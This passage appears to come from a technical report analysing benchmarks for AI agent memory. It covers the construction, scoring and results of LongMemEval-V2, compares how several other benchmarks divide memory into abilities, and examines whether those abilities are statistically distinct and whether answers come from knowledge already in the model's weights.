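One graduate student and three undergraduates wrote the questions after using the sites and reading the trajectories. At least one other annotator checked each answer and whether the trajectories supported it. The annotators accepted only answers that a person could see in a screenshot, even where the text outline of a page stated the same fact more clearly. They dropped or rewrote questions that current models could answer from general knowledge. The best of seven models later answered 14.1% of the questions correctly without any history.

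Wu and colleagues next used Codex to find the trajectories that contained the answer to each question. Codex searched the trajectories in small batches and had to point to visible evidence in a screenshot. For a workflow question, the trajectory had to show the key steps, not just have a similar goal. If a question needed several pieces of evidence, such as the two ServiceNow forms, Codex made a separate list of trajectories for each piece. It searched failed episodes as carefully as successful ones, because the answers to many questions appear only in failed or unfinished attempts. People then settled the unclear cases and checked the trajectories chosen for the haystacks.

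From these lists, a program selected a small group of trajectories for the three WebArena sites (44) and another for ServiceNow (49), enough to cover every question that has evidence in the recordings. To make the small tier of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues added other trajectories until each group had 100, or about 25 million tokens. All questions about the WebArena sites share one haystack, and those about ServiceNow share the other.

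The medium tier has a separate haystack for each question, with about 500 trajectories and 115 million tokens. Each haystack combines the trajectories selected to answer the question with others that, according to the lists, don't contain the answer. In the small tier, another trajectory may happen to contain the same evidence, which gives a memory system a second chance to find it. The medium tier excludes these extra copies, except any that the lists miss. A lower score on the medium tier can therefore come from the longer history or from fewer copies of the evidence.

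### How a memory system takes the test

The test separates storing, searching and answering:

Insert(h₁), Insert(h₂), …, Insert(hₙ)

c = Query(q)

answer = Reader(q, c)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the trajectories in the haystack, q is the question, which may include a screenshot, and c is the evidence that the memory system returns. The system receives all the trajectories before the question, so it can't tailor its notes to the question. The evidence may contain text and images, and the evaluation software cuts it off at 200,000 tokens.

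This limit is less than 1% of a small haystack, less than 0.2% of a medium one, and below the average length of a single trajectory. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), which reuses the small tier, reports a median trajectory length of 103,886 tokens, so one or two typical trajectories would fill the space.

Most answers need much less. The same study divided the trajectories into 1,889 single-page visits with a median length of 7,261 tokens, and 278 of the 295 questions that the benchmark scores by fixed rules were still answerable. A memory system that finds the right pages can return them with room to spare.

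The reader is always Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. Wu and colleagues instruct it to answer from the evidence as an experienced colleague would, to reply UNKNOWN instead of guessing, and to explain what is wrong if the question rests on a false assumption. They adjusted these instructions until the reader scored near zero without evidence and as high as possible with ideal evidence. UNKNOWN always counts as wrong, so a system gets no credit for declining to guess.

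Fixed rules score most answers by matching phrases or multiple-choice options. For gotcha and premise questions, another model, GPT-5.2, compares the answer with a reference answer written by the annotators. An answer to a gotcha question passes if it contains at least one correct point and contradicts none of the others.

An answer to a premise question normally passes if it identifies the false assumption. But GPT-5.2 is also instructed to pass an answer that says the model can't check because it has no access to the user's particular site, which a system with no memory could truthfully say. In practice the reader rarely benefits, since it answers only 1.3% of all questions correctly without evidence. A different reader that often makes this disclaimer could score higher without having better memory.

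### The memory systems

Wu and colleagues compared plain retrieval with three more elaborate systems, two of which they designed. Plain retrieval returns the six recorded pages that most resemble the question, each with the page before and after it. A second version adds notes that a language model wrote about each trajectory when it was stored.

AgentRunbook-R, the first of the paper's own designs, extends this approach with three searchable collections. The first contains recorded pages with their neighbours. The second contains descriptions of events, such as "a banner appeared after the reply", which a model writes by comparing each page with the next. The third contains two notes per trajectory, one on the procedure and one on useful facts and pitfalls. When a question arrives, a controller model writes up to five searches for pages, one for events and one for notes, instead of searching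 with the question itself. It may skip collections that seem irrelevant.

The question about the extra Resolve button shows why this can help. The controller wrote one search for the top right of the incident form and another for the same area of the change-request form, and the results included both forms. A single search with the whole question could easily return several copies of one form and none of the other.

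Without special preparation, Codex treats the trajectories as files on a disk, which it opens, searches for words and scans with short programs it writes. AgentRunbook-C, the other design by Wu and colleagues, gives Codex written instructions, summaries of all the trajectories and a small program for inspecting one trajectory at a time. Codex then returns a short written analysis and at most 20 recorded pages. On the medium tier, unprepared Codex ran an average of 21.8 commands per question to explore the raw files. With AgentRunbook-C, it ran an average of 1.2 such commands and used the prepared summaries and program 18.0 times.

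### Accuracy and query time

Wu and colleagues found a steep trade-off between accuracy and time. The table gives the share of all 451 questions answered correctly and the average time each system took to return its evidence.

| System | Small tier | Time | Medium tier | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 1.3% | 0 s | 1.3% | 0 s |
| Plain retrieval | 42.8% | 0.1 s | 38.1% | 0.1 s |
| Plain retrieval with notes | 51.0% | 0.2 s | 45.9% | 0.3 s |
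| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 26.9 s | 57.0% | 25.8 s |
| Codex | 69.9% | 177.2 s | 68.7% | 185.8 s |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 108.3 s | 70.1% | 139.9 s |

Adding notes to plain retrieval raised its score by about eight percentage points and barely increased query time. AgentRunbook-R scored another 8 to 11 points higher, and its score fell less than plain retrieval's when the haystack grew. It takes 26 seconds, mostly for the controller's reasoning, and Wu and colleagues report a much shorter time when the controller doesn't reason before writing its searches.

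These times start when the question arrives, so they exclude the time spent storing memories. AgentRunbook-R has a model describe every step from one page to the next. At 28 pages per trajectory, a small haystack needs about 2,700 descriptions before anyone asks a question. AgentRunbook-C writes no such descriptions in advance, but its accuracy requires a longer wait for each answer. A wait of nearly two minutes may be acceptable once at the start of a long task, but it would be a burden for an agent that consults its memory at every step.

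On the small tier, AgentRunbook-C answered 338 questions correctly and Codex 315, a statistically significant difference. On the medium tier, they answered 316 and 310 correctly, a gap too small to show which system is more accurate. AgentRunbook-C's clearer advantage on that tier was speed, as it took about 46 seconds less per question.

The comparison between retrieval and coding agents is harder to interpret because the two groups also use different models. AgentRunbook-R uses the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5-9B as its controller, while Codex and AgentRunbook-C run on the stronger GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning effort set very high. Part of the 16-point gap between AgentRunbook-R and AgentRunbook-C may therefore come from the model instead of how each system stores and searches its records.

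The fixed reader can't remove this difference, because a memory system may do some of the reader's work. For the question about mandatory fields on the forum, AgentRunbook-C returned an analysis that named Title and Forum as required and Body as optional, so the reader had little left to do but copy the answer. AgentRunbook-C's instructions also tell Codex to say clearly when the evidence contradicts the question. In real use, an agent benefits from a memory system that can interpret its own records, but here it means the scores measure searching and reasoning together.

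### Where the systems fail

Wu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by cause. They called a retrieval miss major when the evidence came from none of the task types that contained the answer, and minor when it came from the right type of task but the wrong trajectory. If the system returned a trajectory with the answer and the reader still got it wrong, they counted a reading error. They kept failures on gotchas and premise questions separate.

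AgentRunbook-R made fewer retrieval and reading errors than plain retrieval with notes, but it did no better on premise questions. It passes relevant pages to the reader without comment, and the reader tends to use them to answer the question as asked, even if they show that its premise is false. For example, a person who asks about the Resolve button on the change-request form might get a description of the one on the incident form. AgentRunbook-C did better on these questions because it can note the false premise in its analysis.

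Wu and colleagues note that the memory system can also contribute to reading errors, because it chooses which pages to return and how to present them. It can return a trajectory but leave out the page that contains the answer.

### What the scores by ability contain

Wu and colleagues also report scores by ability. The next table gives the percentages on the small tier, followed by the medium tier.

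| System | Static | Dynamic | Workflow | Gotchas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 47 / 43 | 43 / 41 | 42 / 29 | 21 / 24 |
| Plain retrieval with notes | 52 / 49 | 50 / 47 | 53 / 43 | 41 / 31 |
| AgentRunbook-R | 66 / 63 | 58 / 61 | 53 / 47 | 31 / 34 |
| Codex | 80 / 78 | 67 / 65 | 58 / 61 | 59 / 52 |
| AgentRunbook-C | 82 / 79 | 72 / 70 | 73 / 61 | 48 / 45 |

There are five abilities but only four columns. The published scores fit totals of 189, 127, 106 and 29 questions in the four columns. For instance, a score of 0.471 on static questions equals 89 out of 189. The one exception is plain retrieval's 0.405 on dynamic questions in the medium tier, which matches no whole number out of 127. It is probably a misprint for 0.409 (52 out of 127), which gives the published overall score.

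The four totals add up to 451, the size of the benchmark. The correct answers in the four columns, added together, also match the overall score of every system that uses a memory, to within a thousandth. The premise questions must therefore be included in these columns.

*What Is This Memory Useful For?* reports that fixed rules score 295 of the 451 questions, which leaves 156 for the judge model. The judge scores only gotchas and premise questions. Since there are 29 gotchas, 127 questions should be premise questions, which is 30% of the 422 questions in the static, dynamic and workflow columns.

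The "dynamic" column is unlikely to be a mislabelled column of premise questions, although it also has 127 questions and the static and workflow columns together have 295. Wu and colleagues say that AgentRunbook-R did not improve on premise questions, yet in the dynamic column it scores 9 points above plain retrieval with notes on the small tier and 14 points above on the medium tier. They also report scores for dynamic questions in their test without any history, which left out the premise questions. The matching numbers are probably a coincidence, and each premise question probably counts under the ability of the ordinary question it resembles.

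In either case, the table gives no separate score for premise awareness. AgentRunbook-C's static score of 82%, for example, may combine a higher score on ordinary questions about pages with a lower score on questions with false assumptions, or the reverse. A developer who wants to know whether a system can recognise false assumptions needs the scores for individual questions.

The reader's published score on workflow questions without any evidence is 9.4%, but the decimal point is most likely in the wrong place. A score of 9.4% would mean 10 correct answers out of 106. With one correct dynamic answer and four correct gotcha answers, the total would be 15 out of 451, or 3.3%, but the published overall score is 1.3%. A single correct workflow answer would be 0.94% and would bring the total to 6 out of 451, which is 1.3%.

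The gotcha scores are real but very uncertain. With 29 questions, each one is worth 3.4 percentage points. The usual estimate of uncertainty for a proportion p measured on n questions is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For AgentRunbook-R's 31%, this gives a margin of about 17 points in either direction, so its true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 48%. For scores near 50%, the margin is about 18 points. On the small tier, Codex answered 17 gotcha questions correctly and AgentRunbook-C answered 14, a difference too small to show that the extra instructions made Codex worse at spotting traps.

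### When the right evidence is supplied

A low score on LongMemEval-V2 could mean the memory system failed to find the evidence or that the evidence was hard to use. To distinguish the two, Wu and colleagues ran an oracle study in which they gave models the trajectories known to contain the answers. They left out the premise questions because those test something other than the ordinary use of evidence.

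Given the complete trajectories, Qwen3.5-9B answered 59.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4-mini answered 65.3%. Both models missed more than a third of the answers even though they didn't have to search the haystack. A single trajectory can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, with dozens of similar pages, and the answer may be one label on one page.

Accuracy rose to 86.3% when Wu and colleagues supplied only the pages around the answer, together with notes on the procedure and possible pitfalls. Codex reached 89.7% when it received the complete trajectories as files and answered the questions itself. It could look through the files in several steps instead of reading everything at once.

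Qwen3.5-9B scored 59.6% with the complete, correct trajectories, but 74.9% as the reader for AgentRunbook-C, which had to find its evidence among 100 trajectories. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because only the second includes premise questions and the coding agent's analysis helped the reader. Still, the gap suggests that choosing the right few pages matters at least as much as choosing the right episode, and that finding the correct trajectory and returning all of it is not enough.

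Gotchas were the exception, with models answering only about half correctly even when given the evidence. There were only 29 gotcha questions, but chance is extremely unlikely to explain the gap. At the overall rate of 86.3%, models would have answered about 25 correctly, rather than about 15. Even if a recording shows an empty list and, several pages later, a filter that someone switched off, the model still has to work out that the filter caused the empty list and that the new employee's screenshot shows the same situation.

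This also limits how well the gotcha scores measure memory. Codex's 59% on the small tier is about as high as the scores with perfect evidence, and AgentRunbook-C's 48% is close to them, so better searching might not raise either score much. Developers might improve results on these questions more by having the system work out the cause of each failure when it stores the episode and save that explanation with the pages.

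## Other ways of dividing memory, and whether the abilities are separate

LongMemEval-V2 divides memory into five abilities, and other benchmarks divide it differently. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of memory for agents that work with images as well as text, classifies 82 benchmark records. The choice of division matters because developers use the score for each ability to decide what to improve. When a system scores 80% on one ability and 30% on another, working on the weaker one only makes sense if the two scores measure different things.

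### The other schemes

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduces MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark built around four competencies taken from theories of human memory. Accurate retrieval means extracting the correct snippet in response to a query. Test-time learning means acquiring new behaviour or skills during use, without further training. Long-range understanding means answering questions about a whole text of at least 100,000 tokens. Selective forgetting means revising, overwriting or removing stored information when later evidence contradicts it.

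Most of the benchmark's 2,071 questions come from existing collections of long texts, none of which are agent trajectories. The harness feeds these texts to the agent in chunks. To test learning, for example, the agent sees labelled messages to a bank, then sorts new ones into 77 categories. To test forgetting, it reads a list in which a rewritten, false version follows each true fact, and has to answer according to the later version.

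The earlier *LongMemEval* benchmark of chat histories names five abilities: information extraction, multi-session reasoning, temporal reasoning, knowledge updates and abstention. Hu, Wang and McAuley group its questions under a single ability, accurate retrieval, since most of them mainly require finding the right parts of a long conversation.

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides memory according to whether a system is retrieving, updating or condensing information. It tests retrieval through recall (when things happened and in what order) and causal inference (which conditions an action needed, and which states depended on others). State updating is keeping track of changes, including ones the agent never directly saw. State abstraction is filtering out redundant material and keeping the key information. Annotators wrote 2,496 questions, 12 for each real trajectory, from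 work such as web navigation, software engineering and database queries. Programs generated another 1,200 from simulated environments. Each question concerns a single trajectory, and Zhao and colleagues list not testing memory across tasks as a limitation.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EMemBench*, divide memory by the reasoning that a question requires. An agent plays a text adventure or a survival game with pictures, and a program then writes about 80 questions from the log of that episode. There are seven types:

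- Single-hop: how many wooden swords the agent had at step 120.
- Multi-hop: what it did four steps before it first slept.
- Induction: its longest unbroken run of upward moves.
- Spatial: the direction of the nearest lake at step 103.
- Temporal: whether its food ran low before it first collected wood.
- Logical: what caused its death.
- Adversarial: when it first did something that it never did.

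*Memoria-Bench* has three families of questions, called temporal aggregation, multi-hop memory reasoning and long-range state tracking. Its trajectories come from research, coding and science agents and can run to millions of tokens. The questions ask for details that a summary would leave out.

EvoMemBench, by Wang and colleagues, divides memory along two axes. One separates in-episode from cross-episode memory. The other separates knowledge (facts, preferences, rules), which supports later answers, from execution (steps already done, intermediate results, routines), which supports later actions. On a ServiceNow site, for example, the fact that a warranty field exists is knowledge, while the route to it and the filter the agent has just set are execution. PAST-Bench adds four capabilities of its own.

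### How the schemes line up

The table matches the schemes by their definitions and example questions, so the matches are approximate. A dash means that a scheme has no category for that ability, although some of its questions may still require it.

| What the question requires | LongMemEval-V2 | MemoryAgentBench | AMA-Bench | Memoria-Bench | EMemBench | EvoMemBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
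| Finding a recorded fact | Static state recall | Accurate retrieval | Recall | – | Single-hop | Knowledge (retention) |
| Combining several records | – | Accurate retrieval | – | Multi-hop reasoning | Multi-hop | – |
| Order and timing | – | Accurate retrieval | Recall | Temporal aggregation | Temporal | – |
| Following a changing state | Dynamic state tracking | – | State updating | State tracking | – | Execution, in-episode |
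| Causes and preconditions | – | – | Causal inference | – | Logical | – |
| Replacing outdated facts | – | Selective forgetting | State updating | – | – | Knowledge (revision) |
| Patterns in a whole history | – | Long-range understanding | State abstraction | – | Induction | – |
| Reusable procedures and rules | Workflow knowledge | Test-time learning | – | – | – | Knowledge and execution, cross-episode |
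| Rejecting a false assumption | Premise awareness | – | – | – | Adversarial | – |
| Local traps | Environment gotchas | – | – | – | – | – |
| Positions and directions | – | – | – | – | Spatial | – |

Only LongMemEval-V2 has a category for local traps, and only EMemBench has one for space. Only EvoMemBench divides memory partly by the boundary between episodes. Much of what the other schemes test is, in this report's terms, memory of a single long record, such as a novel, a chat or one trajectory.

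Research groups disagree about which benchmarks test which abilities. Wu and colleagues credit AMA-Bench and EMemBench with testing gotchas, although neither has a category for them. Li and colleagues don't credit MemoryAgentBench with testing temporal reasoning, although one of its datasets has questions about which event comes next in a novel. Four of the papers include a table comparing benchmarks by ability, and in each table only the paper's own benchmark covers every ability. Researchers choose abilities partly to show what earlier work lacked, which is a reasonable way to design a benchmark but isn't evidence that the abilities are distinct.

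### What would show that two abilities are distinct

Suppose static recall and workflow knowledge are the same skill. Let s be how much of that skill a system has, f(s) its static score and g(s) its workflow score. One test may be harder than the other, but neither score falls as s rises. Two results are then impossible, except by chance.

One is a crossover, in which a single change to the system raises f and lowers g. Neither increasing nor reducing s can move the two scores in opposite directions.

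The other is what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. Change A lowers f and spares g, while change B, made to the same original system, lowers g and spares f. A single skill underlying both f and g can't explain this, because A would have to leave the system with less of that skill than B did, and B with less than A did. Doctors use the same logic with patients. If one brain injury impairs speech and spares comprehension, and another does the reverse, speech and comprehension depend at least partly on different parts of the brain.

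Change A alone is weaker evidence, because the questions behind g may be too easy or too hard to reveal a moderate loss of the same skill.

### Removing one store at a time

Wu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on AgentRunbook-R, removing its three collections (recorded pages, event descriptions and notes) one at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the small tier, then on the medium tier.

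| Version | Static | Dynamic | Workflow | Gotchas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66 / 63 | 58 / 61 | 53 / 47 | 31 / 34 |
| Without recorded pages | 29 / 23 | 55 / 43 | 54 / 38 | 34 / 41 |
| Without event descriptions | 61 / 53 | 56 / 50 | 53 / 43 | 28 / 28 |
| Without notes | 65 / 56 | 61 / 54 | 48 / 40 | 31 / 28 |

The small tier's results look like a double dissociation. Removing the recorded pages lowers the static score from 66% to 29% but leaves the workflow score unchanged. Removing the notes lowers the workflow score and barely changes the static score.

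The two halves differ greatly in strength, though. The published scores fit category sizes of 189 static and 106 workflow questions. With those sizes, removing the pages reduced correct static answers from 125 to 54, far too large a drop to plausibly be chance. Removing the notes reduced correct workflow answers only from 56 to 51. Even if removing the notes spoiled five answers and improved none, a sign test gives a probability of 1 in 16, the chance that five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way. If it spoiled eight and improved three, the evidence would be weaker still.

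The pattern does not hold on the medium tier. Removing the pages reduced the number of correct workflow answers by 10, and removing the notes reduced it by 8, so the workflow score depended on both. Removing the notes also lowered the static score by about as many points as the workflow score.

The event descriptions show no selective effect either. They record what changes after an action, so they should matter most for dynamic questions. On the medium tier, removing them reduced correct answers by 15 on dynamic questions and 18 on static ones.

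Static questions still depend on recorded pages much more than workflow questions do. The workflow score had plenty of room to fall on the small tier, so a floor effect doesn't explain why it held steady. The two kinds of question differ because a question about the exact name of a button needs the page on which the button appears, and a note that condenses 28 pages will usually omit the name. A note or an event description can preserve the order of steps in a task.

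This helps a developer decide what to store. It shows that the questions need different material, but not that a memory system has separate abilities for pages and procedures. A system that stored everything and searched it well might do well on both, while one with poor search would do badly on both.

### EvoMemBench

Wang and colleagues compared many memory methods instead of taking one apart. They ran 15 methods on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and also tested that model, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash without any memory. The methods fall into five groups:

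- Plain or structured retrieval: BM25, Qwen3-Emb-4B and GraphRAG.
- Short-term memory, which compresses the current history: MemAgent and MemoBrain.
- General long-term stores: Mem0, A-MEM, MemOS and MemoryOS.
- Procedural stores, which keep workflows, skills or strategies: AWM, SkillWeaver, AgentKB, ACE and ReasoningBank.
- MemEvolve, which changes the design of the memory itself.

The six datasets adapt existing benchmarks.

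| Setting | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| In-episode knowledge | Questions from MemoryAgentBench on retaining and revising facts | 1,200 |
| In-episode execution | Tool-use dialogues with long, distracting histories | 200 |
| Cross-episode knowledge | Questions from CL-bench (context learning), which supplies new rules and facts in the prompt | 884 |
| Cross-episode execution, tools | Tool-use dialogues on files, vehicles, trading and travel | 200 |
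| Cross-episode execution, web | Two sets of web-search questions | 270 |
| Cross-episode execution, household | Text-based household tasks from ALFWorld | 200 |

Wang and colleagues replaced explicit mentions of files or bookings in the tool-use dialogues with phrases that refer back to earlier turns, so the agent has to remember which file or booking is meant.

No method was best everywhere. Within an episode, memory helped most when the agent could see little of its history. The best method raised the success rate on tool-use dialogues by 14.5 points with a limit of 16,000 tokens and by 8.5 points with 128,000. Reusable strategies did well, and ReasoningBank scored highest at three of the four limits. At 16,000 tokens, the compression methods MemAgent and MemoBrain scored 26% and 25%, below the 28.5% that the model scored with no memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that summaries drop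 exact details needed to track the state of a task, such as the arguments of an earlier tool call.

The kind of memory that worked best across episodes depended on the domain. By each group's average rank, retrieval was best for tool use, general long-term stores for web search, and procedural stores for household tasks. The best single method on the household tasks, however, was A-MEM, a general store, which raised the success rate from about 68% to 82%. Memory built in one tool-use domain tended to help in others, but transfer between kinds of household task was less reliable.

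Wang and colleagues report that memory helps on hard cross-episode knowledge questions and hurts on easy ones. On the easy third, the model scored 52.1% without memory and at most 50.0% with it. On the hard third, it scored 0% without memory and 13.0% with ACE. This finding needs more caution than they give it, because they sorted the background texts into thirds by the same model's score without memory. The hard third contains the texts on which that run did worst, so almost any other run would beat it, with or without memory. The easy third contains texts on which the run did well, partly by luck. Some of the reported pattern would therefore appear even if memory had no effect. GPT-5-mini with no memory scored 14.4% on the hard third, more than any memory method.

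### Retaining facts and revising them

The in-episode knowledge questions test better whether the abilities are separate. Wang and colleagues divide them into retention, where the answer is in the text and stays true, and revision, where a later statement replaces an earlier one. The table compares the model alone with the three memory methods that ranked highest overall.

| Method | Novel events | Chat history | One passage | Several passages | Revised fact | Several revised facts |
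|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 83% | 32% | 64% | 42% | 65% | 10% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 89% | 50% | 73% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| Mem0 | 79% | 52% | 75% | 68% | 49% | 7% |
| A-MEM | 91% | 51% | 60% | 46% | 35% | 5% |

Keyword search raised all four retention scores and lowered both revision scores, which is a crossover. The crossover was larger for A-MEM, which gained 19 points on the chat histories and lost 30 on single revised facts. But only four of the nine methods that Wang and colleagues ran on these questions had a better average rank on retention than the model alone, and all nine did worse than it on single revised facts.

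A single skill can't produce this result, but the two kinds of question may differ because of the length of the text rather than the ability to revise. Both come from MemoryAgentBench, where the novels average 534,000 tokens, the chat histories 355,000 and the longest fact lists 262,000, with shorter lists of 6,000 to 64,000. A model that can read most of a fact list has less to gain from a memory system than one that sees only part of a novel. Testing revision and retention on texts of equal length would show which explanation is right.

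Search is another plausible cause. The old and new versions of a fact share most of their words, so a search for one also finds the other. If the memory system doesn't preserve their order, the model can't tell which came later. A model that reads the whole list in order can tell, and Gemini-3-Flash got 96% of the single revised facts right without any memory system. *STALE* found the same weakness in chat memory.

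### One label, two skills

Two benchmarks can also use the same label for different kinds of questions. Li and colleagues compared their results on EMemBench with those on the conversation benchmark LoCoMo, which also has questions called temporal. On LoCoMo, memory systems improved temporal scores by 16.7 to 34.9 points over a model with the history in its prompt. On EMemBench, the same methods lowered them by 7.1 to 13.9 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to LoCoMo questions usually depending on a few dated facts, which a memory system can retrieve, while a question about a game can depend on the exact order of single steps, which compressed notes blur.

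The explanation is sensible, but the drop depends on the model. The figures match the text-game results for Qwen3-32B, where the temporal score fell from 64.7% to between 50.8% and 57.6%. With GPT-5.1, two of the three memory systems raised the score, including LangMem, which raised it from 54.1% to 70.1%. The comparison therefore gives some reason to doubt that temporal memory is one skill, but it isn't conclusive.

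With LangMem, GPT-5.1's single-hop score fell from 76.7% to 42.7% while its spatial and temporal scores rose. This looks like another crossover, but the two versions answered different questions, because each agent here is asked about the game it played itself and LangMem changed what the agent did as well as what it remembered. Li and colleagues also have a version in which every method answers questions about one fixed game, played by GPT-4.1. The ordinary model did better there relative to the memory agents, with some of the largest shifts on multi-hop and temporal questions.

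### Question format, scoring and mixed questions

Benchmarks often test each ability in its own format and mark it in its own way, so an apparent difference between abilities may come from the format or the marking. MemoryAgentBench scores most answers as right or wrong, but it scores movie recommendations by whether suitable films appear among the top five, and summaries of novels by their overlap with a reference. So a learning score of 40 and an understanding score of 40 don't mean the same thing. In LongMemEval-V2, questions about gotchas, unlike most others, include a screenshot and are marked by a judge model, so a system that reads images poorly would appear to be poor at remembering gotchas.

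The chance of guessing correctly also varies with question format. Li and colleagues' example of a temporal question has a yes-or-no answer, while their multi-hop example has many possible answers. They asked 11 people to play the games and then answer the questions from memory alone, and these people scored 49.1% on temporal questions and 9.8% on multi-hop ones. Some of that gap may reflect better memory for order, but random guessing would also score about 50% on temporal questions if most of them had two possible answers.

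The adversarial questions have the opposite problem, because poor memory can raise an agent's score. With GPT-5.1, Mem0 scored 92.1% on them and the plain model 46.9%, yet on multi-hop questions Mem0 scored 8.7% and the plain model 35.7%. Mem0 showed the same pattern with both other models. An agent whose memory returns little will often say that a question can't be answered, which is correct whenever the event never happened. Li and colleagues inspected errors and found agents that missed the key step and wrongly declared a question unanswerable. Their F1 score partly corrects for this by penalising refusals to answer questions that do have answers, but the separate scores for each ability do not.

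Many questions also need several abilities. To say where someone's spouse died, an agent has to use the latest version of each fact and then combine them. Without a memory system, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 65% of the questions about one revised fact and 10% of those about several. Most of that drop comes from combining facts, although the benchmark classifies both kinds of question as selective forgetting. The LongMemEval-V2 question about 37 orders tests workflow knowledge and a little arithmetic. Low scores on such questions don't show which part the agent got wrong, and scores for two abilities will rise and fall together if their questions require the same skill.

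### Do the scores rise and fall together?

Another approach is to compare many systems. If two abilities are separate, some systems should be good at one and poor at the other, and the two scores should correlate weakly. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score fully predicts the other, and 0 would mean that it has no predictive value.

No one appears to have published such a study for benchmarks of agent trajectories. The closest is *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026), which tests six memory systems on 56 short, constructed dialogues. Each dialogue establishes a fact and then challenges it, for example with a genuine correction or an unreliable rumour. The dialogues follow four kinds of experiment on human memory, such as those in which people learn two competing associations or hear misleading details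 after an event. Six types of question ask what the current value is, what the previous value was, whether anything changed, who supplied the information, which value conflicted with it, and how the changes unfolded.

The systems' scores on the four kinds of dialogue all correlate above 0.85, so scoring each kind separately adds little to the total score. Scores on the six question types correlate less, at 0.78 on average and 0.43 for the least related pair, so what a question asks may matter more than the situation that led to it. But with only six systems, a measured correlation of 0.78 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.97.

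Two of the systems, Graphiti and LangMem, had similar overall scores but differed more on individual question types. Overall, Graphiti scored 62.5% and LangMem 65.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. On questions about the previous value of a fact, Graphiti scored 96.4% and LangMem 67.9%. On questions about the current value, Graphiti scored 66.1% and LangMem 80.4%. The gap on previous values remained significant after Ding and Wu corrected for having made 18 comparisons, but the 14-point gap on current values is less certain. If both gaps are real, doing well on one type of question doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. The two systems differ in too many ways to trace the gaps to one cause.

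The AMA-Bench results, by contrast, suggest that the abilities are closely linked. Zhao and colleagues ran 14 memory systems on the same model, Qwen3-32B, and published scores for all four capabilities. The six pairwise correlations calculated from those scores range from 0.92 to 0.96. With 14 systems, even the lowest implies a true correlation of at least about 0.77. A system that is good at recall on this benchmark is nearly always good at causal inference, updating and abstraction too.

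Removing parts of a system leads to the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues' system, AMA-Agent, stores a graph of which states led to which, and searches it with tools as well as by similarity. Removing the graph lowered its scores on each of the four capabilities by 12 to 17 points, and removing the tools lowered them by 10 to 16. Both changes lowered all four scores, although losing a graph of causes might have been expected to hurt causal inference most.

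High correlations don't prove that there is only one skill. The 14 systems range from 12% to 57% in overall accuracy, and a system that discards most of the trajectory will fail at every kind of question. The same judge model also marked all the answers, which may have raised the correlations. Still, a developer learns little more from AMA-Bench's four scores than from the average.

### Dividing by stage

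The clearest separation in AMA-Bench is between storing memories and searching them. Zhao and colleagues tested four systems on a simulated environment in three ways. They first gave the model the original steps that contain the answer, then the system's own stored version of those steps, which shows what storing had lost. Finally, they let the system search for itself.

| System | Original steps | Stored version | Full system |
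|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Mem1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| A-MEM | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| MemoryBank | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

HippoRAG2 loses little when it stores the steps and a lot when it searches for them, while MemoryBank does the reverse. One general level of quality can't explain why HippoRAG2 does better than MemoryBank when the right entry is supplied but worse when it has to find the entry.

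Ding and Wu found a similar split by reading every wrong answer about who had supplied a piece of information. In some cases the text returned by the memory system no longer contained the source, and in others the source was there but the reader model missed it. Errors by the reader model were about equally common for all six systems, at 6 to 9 cases each. Errors from a missing source ranged from 1 case for Cognee to 20 for Mem0, and were more common in systems that condense their records more heavily.

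*Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* likewise attributes errors to forming, accessing, maintaining or using memory. A developer can act on such a result by changing what the system stores or how it searches its memory. A low score for temporal reasoning or state abstraction doesn't show which of these to change.

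## Telling experience from knowledge already in the weights

The scores in the last two sections count a right answer as a success for the memory system, but the answer may have come from knowledge already in the model's weights. On the LongMemEval-V2 question about 37 past orders, one memory system found the right page number, 4, through a note. A model with no records could reach 4 and get the same score by assuming that the shop lists its newest orders first, as many shops do. The score would also be the same if the system returned a page that didn't contain the answer but mentioned sorting by date, and this prompted the model to use its existing knowledge of online shops.

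A memory system that scored well because its reader model's training data covered ServiceNow may do badly for a company with unusual software that the data didn't cover. A newer reader model could also raise the score without any improvement in the memory. The reader model is therefore a confound, meaning a second possible cause of a high score.

### Discarding questions that models can already answer

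The usual check is a closed-book control, which means asking the same questions without supplying any memory. Wu and colleagues used such checks while writing LongMemEval-V2, putting draft questions to current models on LMArena, a website where visitors can query many models. The models often answered correctly because their weights already contained knowledge of the public versions of ServiceNow, the shop software Magento and the forum software Postmill.

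The annotators filtered and rewrote the drafts until at least two of four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6) got each question wrong. When a question started out with no answer options, they made it multiple choice, using the models' wrong answers as the wrong options.

Wu and colleagues then ran a closed-book control on seven models, leaving out the questions with false premises. The table also shows whether each model had taken part in the filtering.

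| Model | Part in the filter | All questions | Gotchas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 14.1% | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same model | 11.8% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Earlier version | 11.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | None | 11.0% | 31.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | None | 10.1% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Same model | 4.7% | 21.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Earlier version | 2.4% | 10.2% |

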